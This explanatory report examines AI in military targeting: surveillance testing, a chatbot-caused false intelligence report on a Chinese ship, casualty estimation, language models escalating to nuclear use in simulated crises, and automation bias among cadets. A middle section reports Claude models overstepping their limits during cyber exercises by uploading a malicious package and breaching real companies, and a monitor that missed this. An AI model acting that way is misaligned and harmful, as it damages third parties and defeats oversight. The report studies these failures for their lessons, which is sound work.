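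The gatekeeper also made up realistic results, consistent with the disease, when a doctor or machine ordered a test that was missing from the original case. Nori and colleagues had first tried replying "Not Available", but this hinted that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. In surveillance, information is often unavailable because cloud covers the barn or the drone is elsewhere, and a system that has always received answers has had no practice in deciding without them.

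The patient who had drunk hand sanitiser admitted it when asked, but a missile crew has every reason to lie. If the crew learns that analysts look for warm engines, it can put a stove inside a decoy. The test that best separated the explanations would then suggest the wrong one. The software therefore needs to include "decoy" among the possible explanations and estimate how well the enemy could fake each observation.

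Finally, each medical case came with an accepted diagnosis, so the researchers could grade every answer against it. But intelligence staff may learn the truth about a site months later or never, and a strike can destroy the evidence. If they eventually establish the facts in 100 cases and the system was right in 83, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 75 to 90 per cent. That range assumes the 100 cases are typical, but sites that friendly troops later reach may be quite unlike those deep in enemy territory.

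Armed forces could still build a fairer test. They could hide their own vehicles among farm machinery, pay a second team to make decoys, and have the gatekeeper return "no image" as often as real sensors do. Most of the sites should contain nothing military. The testers would know what was at each site, so they could check whether a system that excels at medical diagnosis also stops searching when there is no target to find.

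### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for intelligence reports, and the report went out to the military. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look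 like any other intelligence product.

Armed personnel prepared to board, and aircraft took off. Before the boarding began, officials examined the intelligence behind the report more closely. They discovered that it came from a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions.

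People caught this error by checking the report against its sources. They had time to check because a boarding takes time to prepare, and they may have had a stronger motive than usual because the ship was Chinese. When a building is one of a thousand targets for the first day of a war, people may have neither the time nor the extra motive to check its file.

It matters which mistake the chatbot made, but the published accounts don't establish this. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up its conclusion. But a chatbot could also read too much into a real document. For instance, a manifest might list aluminium tubing, which can be used in bicycles or in centrifuges for enriching uranium. A model that hastily concluded the tubing was for centrifuges would have failed to account for how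 many more ships carry tubing for ordinary uses, without having invented any document.

The accounts also do not name the chatbot. The Maritime Executive points out that older, cheaper chatbots make things up more often than the newest models, so the incident is poor evidence about the best systems. It is better evidence about military procedure, because CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no common standard for catching them.

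### Evidence that failed to change the conclusion

A model can have the right evidence, interpret it correctly, and still act as if it showed the opposite. Anthropic reported such behaviour in September 2026, after investigating four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions for each exercise stated that the model had no internet access, but a faulty setup had given it access.

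In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

In July, Anthropic had largely accepted this reasoning and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the history of the task. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, the fresh copies recognised 79 per cent of these as signs of a real system, compared with 1 per cent in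 the model's reasoning during the incident. So the model was able to interpret the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task prevented it from doing so.

The instructions were a good reason to expect a simulation at first, but not to keep expecting one. Suppose the model began 99 per cent sure that it was in a simulation, and each new observation was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten such independent observations, by Bayes' rule, the chance that the internet was real would be 91 per cent. A reasoner who compares each observation separately with the original 99 per cent and discards it as too weak will remain 99 per cent sure of a simulation, however many observations there are.

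Another of the four models, an internal research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. No observation could count against this idea, because a perfect replica would look exactly like the real thing. Intelligence analysts can make the same mistake when they treat the absence of military activity at a site as evidence that the enemy is hiding it well. The model eventually identified its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, most of the reruns continued the attack.

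Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise. The model rarely questioned whether the shared name made the attack permissible. Accounts of Lavender also describe errors caused by shared names. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

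These were hacking exercises, some lasting more than a day, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. An analyst's assistant has a different job, but it too may start from a confident, false statement, such as the label "Revolutionary Guard facility", and it may have instructions to produce targets. An armed force would have to test whether the assistant would discount contrary evidence, such as a playground, in the same way.

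Anthropic found less of this biased reasoning in later models, and its experiments suggest that more alignment training reduces it. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The company is cautious about the improvement because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

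### Checks for different kinds of error

A model that lacks a fact needs a source for it. It can retrieve the fact if it is on file, and if not, it may be able to get it by requesting a new image. Testers can measure how a model handles missing facts by removing the answer from the files and counting how often it says it can't tell, or asks for more information, instead of answering. Retrieved records also need their original dates attached, as the Minab file did.

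Guarding against invented facts requires checking the model's claims against its sources. The model has to attach a quotation to every factual claim, and an ordinary program confirms that the quoted words appear in the named document. A person, or another model that sees only the claim and the quotation, then judges whether the quotation supports the claim. In the ship case, the first step would have caught a document that didn't exist, and the second might have caught a claim that read too much into a real one. Neither step would detect a mistake in the manifest itself or reveal that four documents all repeat what the same informant said.

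Even occasional invented claims matter in a long report. If each of 20 claims has an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, all 20 will be right in only 67 per cent of reports. A reader who finds three randomly chosen claims sound has learned little about the other 17, and so has to check at least every claim on which the decision depends.

Poor calibration is harder to see in any single report, because a model can cite real documents accurately and still report too much confidence in its interpretation of them. Suppose a system is right in 830 of 1,000 cases. If it marks 500 answers as nearly certain and 490 of those are right, an armed force can proceed with those answers and collect more evidence on the other 500, of which 68 per cent are right. If it reports 95 per cent confidence in all 1,000, the force cannot tell from the confidence scores which 170 are wrong.

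Testing a model's calibration requires many claims with stated probabilities and known outcomes. Short-term predictions can provide some of these. For example, the model can estimate the probability that a vehicle will leave a barn by Friday, and camera footage can show whether it did. Several hundred such predictions would be enough to check calibration. However, a model that is well calibrated on movements may not be on identity, and a new theatre of war or a new kind of decoy could make it less reliable on both. Asking the model the same question several times is easier but proves less. Repetition can reveal random inventions, which tend to differ between answers, but not a mistaken assumption that produces the same wrong answer every time.

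Anthropic's experiment suggests that a fresh copy of the model, given the raw evidence and no task to finish, could catch contrary evidence that the first copy saw and set aside. The fresh copy should not see the first copy's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems read Mythos 5's reasoning and missed the attack because it too accepted the argument that everything was simulated. A human reviewer who starts with a polished summary might be persuaded in the same way.

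Testers can also alter the evidence and run the case again. If they add a school sign and a row of small desks to the file on a supposed barracks and the recommendation doesn't change, it did not depend on the evidence. Mythos 5 sometimes acknowledged the danger and continued, so a block on release like the one suggested for the map check has to operate outside the model. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents.

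A fresh copy of a language model may interpret the evidence without the first copy's bias, but its training has the same gaps, so it can't replace an independent check by another sensor or a well-informed analyst.

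## Estimating the consequences of a strike

Even when the vehicle really is a launcher, someone still has to decide whether destroying it is worth what the attack will do to everyone nearby. Judging the consequences involves three tasks, and a computer could be good at one and useless at another. Predicting a weapon's physical effects is mostly physics, and armed forces have tables and programs for it. Predicting wider effects, such as a hospital losing its electricity or an enemy retaliating, also requires forecasting how people and institutions will respond. Deciding whether the harm is acceptable depends on values as well as forecasts.

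### Collateral damage estimation

American planners estimate civilian harm with a set procedure, which they can follow with or without software. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes it step by step. There is a newer version from July 2024, so some details may have changed. Analysts qualify in the method in five days, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026).

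The analyst starts by confirming that other staff have positively identified the target, and stops if they haven't. The analyst then draws a circle around the target, using one radius that covers almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. If no home, school or other protected object lies inside the circle, the estimate is "low" and the method puts no restrictions on how the crew attacks.

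If something does lie inside the circle, the analyst tries again with smaller circles, each with stricter conditions. The radius shrinks if the crew uses a guided weapon, and again if it uses a particular small guided weapon. It shrinks further if the warhead has a delayed fuse that makes it explode inside the target or underground.

A strike with a "low" estimate can still injure civilians. For the larger circles, the radius is the distance beyond which a standing, unprotected person in summer uniform has less than a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds. Twenty people standing just outside could therefore suffer nearly two serious injuries on average, and the estimate would still be "low". For the smallest circle, civilians are assumed to be indoors, and the radius is the distance beyond which the blast should do less than 1 per cent structural damage to a building.

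The radius also allows for a miss. Suppose 90 per cent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aim point, and the target's true position is within 8 metres of its recorded coordinates 90 per cent of the time. The method combines the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares: √(36 + 64) = 10 metres.

Planners can reduce the expected harm in other ways, but most have drawbacks. Moving the aim point to the far side of a launcher may put a farmhouse outside the expected damage area, but may also leave the launcher working. Detonating the weapon in the air spares buildings but puts people in the open at greater risk. Most fragments fly forwards, so changing the direction of attack can protect a house, though it may take the aircraft over enemy defences.

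If a protected building remains inside the smallest circle, the analyst estimates casualties from its floor area. Take a two-storey clinic measuring 50 by 40 feet, which has 4,000 square feet of floor. If the population table gives five people per 1,000 square feet by day, the clinic holds 20 people. If the weapon would kill or injure a quarter of them, the estimate is five casualties. With one person per 1,000 square feet at night, it falls to one. (These figures are invented.)

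The analyst compares the estimate with the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a limit that political leaders or the regional commander sets for each operation. If the estimate is above the limit, the decision normally goes to a higher authority. If the limit were three, the commander could approve the strike near the clinic at night but would have to refer it upwards during the day.

Once the inputs are fixed, this is arithmetic, and a computer can do it faster than a person and with fewer errors. Klare reports that Maven helped choose the weapons used in Iran as well as the targets. Choosing the inputs leaves more room for judgement. For example, analysts may base the calculation on the nearest building or on the weakest one, and the Joint Chiefs acknowledge that using the weakest can produce a higher casualty estimate for the same strike.

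### Predicted and actual harm

The method leaves out people whose presence planners can't predict, such as passing drivers. It also leaves out weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, which matter when the target is a launcher loaded with missiles. The Joint Chiefs instruct staff never to present the result as a precise casualty count. A drone with a good detector could correct some of these omissions by counting the people inside the circle until the weapon is released, while a population table gives only a typical figure for that type of building.

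Most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, according to a footnote in the 2015 instruction. The estimate offers little protection against these mistakes, because the analyst counts the civilians around a target that other staff have already declared military. If planners believed the school at Minab was part of a naval base, their calculation would have left out the children inside it. The instruction does require the analyst to warn the commander of additional risk when the imagery is more than 90 days old.

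The average accuracy of the estimates is hard to establish because public records rarely pair the estimate for a strike with an independent count of the people it killed. Defense Daily quotes an argument for checking whether the estimates are too high or too low. According to this argument, checking would allow low estimates to be corrected, and correcting high ones would give commanders more freedom to strike without adding to the real danger.

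Multiplying every estimate by the same factor would not be enough, because estimates of zero would stay at zero. If 1,000 strikes each had an estimate of zero, and 20 of them killed five civilians each because a bus passed or the target was wrong, 100 civilians would die. Planners would have to add an allowance of 0.1 deaths per strike, and preferably find out which kinds of strike caused the deaths.

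The count after a strike can be wrong too. The American review of the Barisha raid recorded no civilian harm because it classed the men in the van as hostile. Anyone who checked an estimate of zero civilian harm against that record would mark the estimate correct.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, thinks this kind of checking matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that without it nobody can say whether AI tools are making things better or worse. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

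### How certain an attacker should be

A casualty estimate covers the harm to bystanders. An attacker also has to allow for the chance that the target itself is a mistake, and a simple rule shows how the two combine. Let *p* be the probability that the target is correct, *V* the value of hitting it (including any attacks this prevents), *H* the harm if it is wrong, and *C* the harm to bystanders either way. All except *p* are in the same units. A correct strike is worth *V* − *C*, and a mistaken one costs *H* + *C*. Weighting each result by its probability gives the expected result:

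*p*(*V* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)(*H* + *C*) = *p*(*V* + *H*) − (*H* + *C*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than (*H* + *C*)/(*V* + *H*).

| Value if correct (*V*) | Harm if wrong (*H*) | Bystander harm (*C*) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0 | more than 90% |
| 10 | 180 | 0 | more than 95% |
| 10 | 90 | 5 | more than 95% |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | impossible |
| 30 | 90 | 0 | more than 75% |

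In the fourth row, the harm to bystanders would equal the value of the strike, so the result would not be positive even with complete certainty about the target.

The rule applies to each target, not to the average of a list. Israeli officers said a check had found Lavender's selections 90 per cent accurate. If half the names on such a list were 99 per cent certain and the other half 81 per cent, the list would average 90 per cent, but half the attacks would be on people identified with only 81 per cent certainty.

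The rule also gives the value of a second look. At 85 per cent certainty, with the values in the first row, attacking at once has an expected result of −5. Suppose a new image would confirm 90 per cent of real launchers and wrongly confirm 10 per cent of other vehicles. Waiting for the image and attacking only if it confirms the launcher raises the expected result to 6.3. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the vehicle will have driven away by then, the expected result of waiting is still about 3. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that armed forces already recognise "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

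Surveillance data can help estimate *p* and *C*, but they don't supply *V* or *H*. A launcher's value depends on how many others the enemy has, whether it has missiles to fire, and what the campaign is trying to achieve. The harm of a mistake includes the deaths it causes, and somebody has to decide how heavily to weigh them against destroying a launcher. If an officer triples the target's value, as in the last row of the table, the required certainty falls from 90 to 75 per cent without any new evidence about what the target is. Editing one field in the software would have the same effect instantly.

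The law also requires more certainty than this calculation sometimes does. If a target's value were set at 1,000 and the harm of a mistake at 90, the rule would permit an attack at 9 per cent certainty, when the building was ten times as likely to be a school as a headquarters. The principle of distinction doesn't allow a target's value to make up for that much doubt. An earlier version of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction (2009) defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object is a legitimate military target, with no lower standard for valuable targets.

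Proportionality also differs from the sum, because it depends on whether the harm is excessive, not on whether one number is larger than another. The duty to take precautions can rule out a strike even when the sum is positive, for instance if a smaller bomb would destroy the same launcher and kill fewer people. The sum can still show when requiring 90 per cent confidence is too weak, but a positive result does not make an attack lawful.

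### Electricity, water and hospitals

Some of the worst effects of a strike occur far outside the weapon's radius. In their 2009 instruction, the Joint Chiefs place hospitals, water treatment plants and dams among the most sensitive protected objects, and most power stations and pumping stations in a second category. Power grids often serve both soldiers and civilians, which makes them "dual-use" targets. Planners must count civilians who work inside such a target as casualties. However, the casualty worksheet in the 2015 version of the instruction covers only people within the weapon's radius, so it would include two technicians at a substation but not the patients of a hospital 3 kilometres away that depends on the substation for power.

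Specialists calculate some distant effects when physics largely determines them. One Pentagon agency models the spread of a chemical cloud, and the Naval Oceanographic Office estimates casualties from a broken dam. The loss of a hospital's electricity is harder to model because it depends on fuel deliveries, repair crews and decisions by both sides.

Suppose a strike on a substation would cut mains power to 40 patients who rely on powered equipment. There is a 25 per cent chance that the power will be off for longer than the generator's fuel lasts, and a 40 per cent chance that nobody will then bring fuel or move the patients. If 30 per cent of the patients would die in that case, the expected number of deaths is 40 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 1.2. But planners are unlikely to know any of these percentages well. If each could be half or double the stated figure, the expected number of deaths could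 be anywhere from 0.15 to 9.6. If the substation also runs the town's water pumps, the strike would cause further illness over the following weeks.

A computer could still improve on current practice. With a map of the grid, it could list every hospital and pumping station that a substation supplies, which a hurried planner may not think to check. It could also recalculate the range as reports on fuel and repairs come in. But it could not make the range narrow without information that somebody would have to collect inside enemy territory.

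The risk of a wider war is even harder to quantify. Under the 2015 instruction, commanders mark a target as "sensitive" if the political consequences of striking it might exceed limits set for the operation, and the target then needs separate approval. A chemical plant or a dam can also need this approval, even when the casualty estimate is low. There is no reference table for how a government will react, so the commander's staff have to forecast the consequences themselves.

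### Target counts and war aims

A strike's value to a campaign also depends on the other strikes. If two bridges cross a river, destroying one may only slow the enemy's lorries, while destroying both stops them. A program that scores each bridge separately will undervalue destroying the pair, and will go on recommending a strike on the second bridge even after the lorries can cross by ferry instead. Designers can program such connections only if somebody can say how the campaign is supposed to succeed.

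Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that armed forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether more strikes lead to victory. He argues that in the strikes on Iran, leaders overlooked this question and "conflated speed/scale with military victory". O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July Admiral Cooper of US Central Command had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

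Those facts show that a high target count didn't produce victory, but they don't show that it caused the failure. The war might have gone the same way with fewer strikes and better goals. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed, which suggests that people set them too narrow a task. A government could instead ask a computer to forecast the outcome of a whole campaign, but the computer, like human strategists, would have little evidence to learn from. A launcher detector can learn from thousands of pictures, while there are few comparable wars and each happened only once.

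### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models handle escalation by giving them invented crises. The models have to both forecast events and choose an action, so the tests are better evidence of how a model might advise a government than of whether it could predict the effects of one strike.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

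Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice.

The forecasts are most relevant to estimating a strike's consequences. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. Predictions could be badly wrong when a deadline approached. On the last turn of one game, Gemini forecast a large conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign. Gemini had correctly identified GPT-5.2's pattern of behavior, but GPT-5.2's situation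 had changed. A detector fails for a similar reason when it is moved from desert to snow.

Payne's deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. The models also competed for territory in games they could only win or lose, which may have discouraged concessions. There were no human players for comparison.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of long games. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model advised and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

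In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose to use the weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The average rate was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. This difference may not reflect bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

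The answers were also inconsistent. When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked such a model for advice would learn little from one answer, and could keep asking until he got the answer he wanted.

The rates of nuclear use differ widely between the two studies, partly because of how the researchers counted. If each decision were independent, a model that used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of its decisions would use them at least once in 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The rest of the difference is probably because each side in Payne's games had to respond to the other's escalation, while Jensen and colleagues asked about one moment at a time.

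The language of the question can also affect whether a model recommends a strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two fictional nations, only one of which has nuclear weapons. Nine models chose a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). The researchers varied only the language, so the likely consequences of a strike stayed the same. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

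These tests have no correct answers to grade against. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format did not let models ask for more information, which is often the best advice. When they added "None of the above" to a small sample, models chose it for 19 per cent of the escalation answers. Newer models may behave differently. The instability is a stronger finding than any particular rate of escalation, because giving different advice on the same facts is a problem whichever answer is right.

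### Whether proportionality can be calculated

Language models can state the law on proportionality. A sample question in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of military knowledge, describes a target whose destruction would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct option restates the duties of proportionality and precautions. A model can choose it without deciding whether 15 casualties are excessive, and the question doesn't include enough information to decide that.

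The argument that no computer can make the decision starts from the lack of a common unit for comparing civilian lives with military advantage. The ICRC accepts that software, including programs that estimate collateral damage, may inform the decision, but holds that technical indicators can never replace human judgement, for which people remain legally responsible.

Training a network on examples doesn't avoid the problem, because it would reproduce the standards of whoever labelled past strikes "excessive", just as it would reproduce the standards of whoever labelled people as fighters or civilians. Tests of models have the same problem. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of models' targeting choices, draws on military practice for its thresholds of acceptable civilian harm, so a model that scored well would match what armed forces accept, even if they shouldn't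 accept it.

Commanders have not relied on unaided judgement about air strikes, although the usual reply is that people have no formula either and weigh the same facts differently. They used a casualty cutoff value, which varied between operations. A strike with an estimate of four casualties might need only a local commander's approval in one campaign and a higher authority's in another. Jensen and colleagues give stark disagreement among experts as a reason for leaving human answers out of their study of nuclear choices, but disagreement about nuclear crises doesn't measure disagreement about air strikes.

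The US military dropped the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that such values were critical because they forced commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. But Lloyd Austin, a general who later became defense secretary, was known for giving commanders flexibility when a cutoff value would have blocked their strikes.

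A machine could apply a preset limit consistently without weighing the harm against the military gain itself. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes how people can restrict an autonomous weapon's target types, area, duration and effects in advance. It concludes that users need "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in order to limit them as the law requires. That certainty is easier to reach when the target is a radar on an empty ridge than when it is a vehicle in a town, where the number of people nearby can change before the weapon arrives.

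Applying the same casualty limit to every strike has its own danger, because the limit does not depend on what the attack gains. A limit of five would allow a program to kill five civilians to destroy a single lorry. Across 1,000 strikes, it could permit 5,000 casualties without anybody having considered the total. The Joint Chiefs and the French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), treat collateral damage estimation as support for a commander's decision, not as a substitute for it. In a system built on that principle, the program could block any strike above the limit but could not approve one below it. A person would still have to decide whether destroying the launcher justified the expected deaths, whether one or four.

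## How well people check a machine's interpretation

Leaving the final decision to a commander is supposed to protect against the software's mistakes. Admiral Cooper of US Central Command has promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Newswav. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them.

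That distinction protects people only if reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 900 of them are correct. One reviewer catches 70 of the 100 errors but also rejects 45 correct targets. That leaves 885 approved targets, of which 96.6 per cent are correct. Another reviewer catches ten errors and approves everything else, so 90.9 per cent of the approved targets are correct, barely more than the software's 90 per cent.

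Scepticism alone doesn't make a reviewer's approvals more accurate. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who distrusts it and rejects half of the proposals at random will approve 500 targets, of which about 50 will be wrong. There will be fewer mistaken strikes, but each strike will be as likely to be a mistake as before.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

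*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, for instance by accepting the label "launcher" when the picture plainly shows a crane's hook. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm. Centcom staff who expected Maven to flag outdated records may have made errors of omission if they took the lack of a flag to mean a record was current.

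The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a program's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the program is more reliable. This is especially dangerous when the program advises against a strike. A reviewer who distrusts the software may approve an attack on children despite its warning that the target is a school, just as a trusting reviewer may do so when it labels a school bus a launcher. Commanders bypassed sound warnings of this sort before the Minab strike, though CNN's sources blamed haste, not distrust.

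Reviewers have an understandable reason to check less as software improves. If a program is right 99 times in 100 and a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer will work for nearly 17 hours, on average, to find one error. *Automation bias and Verification Complexity*, a 2016 review of earlier experiments that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more errors from relying too much on software when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

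Better software may reduce mistaken strikes by less than its test scores suggest. Suppose an upgrade cuts the errors in a list of 1,000 targets from 100 to 50, but reviewers come to trust the software more and catch only 20 per cent of its errors instead of 60 per cent. They would miss 40 errors both before and after the upgrade.

Psychologists first studied automation bias in civilian settings. In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka and colleagues ran in 1999, people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice when their instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

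Research on military decisions came later and relied largely on civilians or on questions about attitudes. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military identification task. They found that over-reliance on AI followed a pattern seen in other subjects, where people who know a little are the most overconfident. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed American cadets about future war. In surveys of this kind, some military groups trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about how it should be used and overseen. Such surveys can't show what the same people will do when a program contradicts them.

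### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the 2022 task to cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

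Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using a guide to three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They first practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and with feedback after each. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

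In eight of the nine conditions, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice.

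Kahn and colleagues based their main comparison on the five easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the guide. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and accuracy in practice.

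Cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it hadn't. The public changed between 11 and 12 per cent in both cases. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues found that the two groups made the opposite error, rejecting correct AI advice, at almost the same rate. Cadets did so in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protected cadets from automation bias didn't make them better at accepting correct advice.

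The 44 per cent figure may greatly overstate aversion to the AI, because the published table seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Four of the nine conditions used AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have had about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the table includes 516. If the table does include rounds of agreement, a cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from a participant's confidence in the first answer.

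The finding on automation bias is better supported, but the study can't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers and were better at the task to begin with. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is about what guessing would give. The public also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowing about technology.

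Real reviewers may do worse than these cadets. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the software's box and label on the picture from the start. The advice was wrong about half the time, which gave the cadets more reason to stay alert than a usually correct system would. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and the experiment didn't measure errors of omission.

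### Minutes per target

Software lets a small staff handle far more targets, which can leave fewer people to check each one. Kahn and colleagues cite a comparison in which 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Suppose a staff of 20 must review 1,000 targets in a day. If each person works 12 hours and spends half of that time on briefings, handovers and other duties, the staff has 120 hours for reviewing, or 7.2 minutes per target. If two people must check each target separately, each has 3.6 minutes. That may be enough time to read a summary and look at a picture, but not to trace a report to its source or wait for a new image.

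How the staff divide their time can matter as much as how much they have. If 30 of the 1,000 targets are wrong and a seven-minute review catches 20 per cent of errors, quick reviews of the whole list would catch six. If a two-hour review catches 80 per cent, reviewing 60 targets chosen at random would catch one or two. But if a program could pick out 60 doubtful targets, such as those with old records or a school nearby on a public map, and 20 of the 30 errors were among them, two-hour reviews would catch 16. No one would review the other 940 targets, ten of which would be wrong.

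American officials have published figures on the speed of targeting but not on how people review it. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces in the war with Iran to "compress targeting timelines from days into seconds". Stanley also said that synchronising targeting in the Middle East now takes hours instead of weeks. The seconds may be the time software takes to assemble a file. Stanley didn't say how long a person spent on each target or how many proposals reviewers refused.

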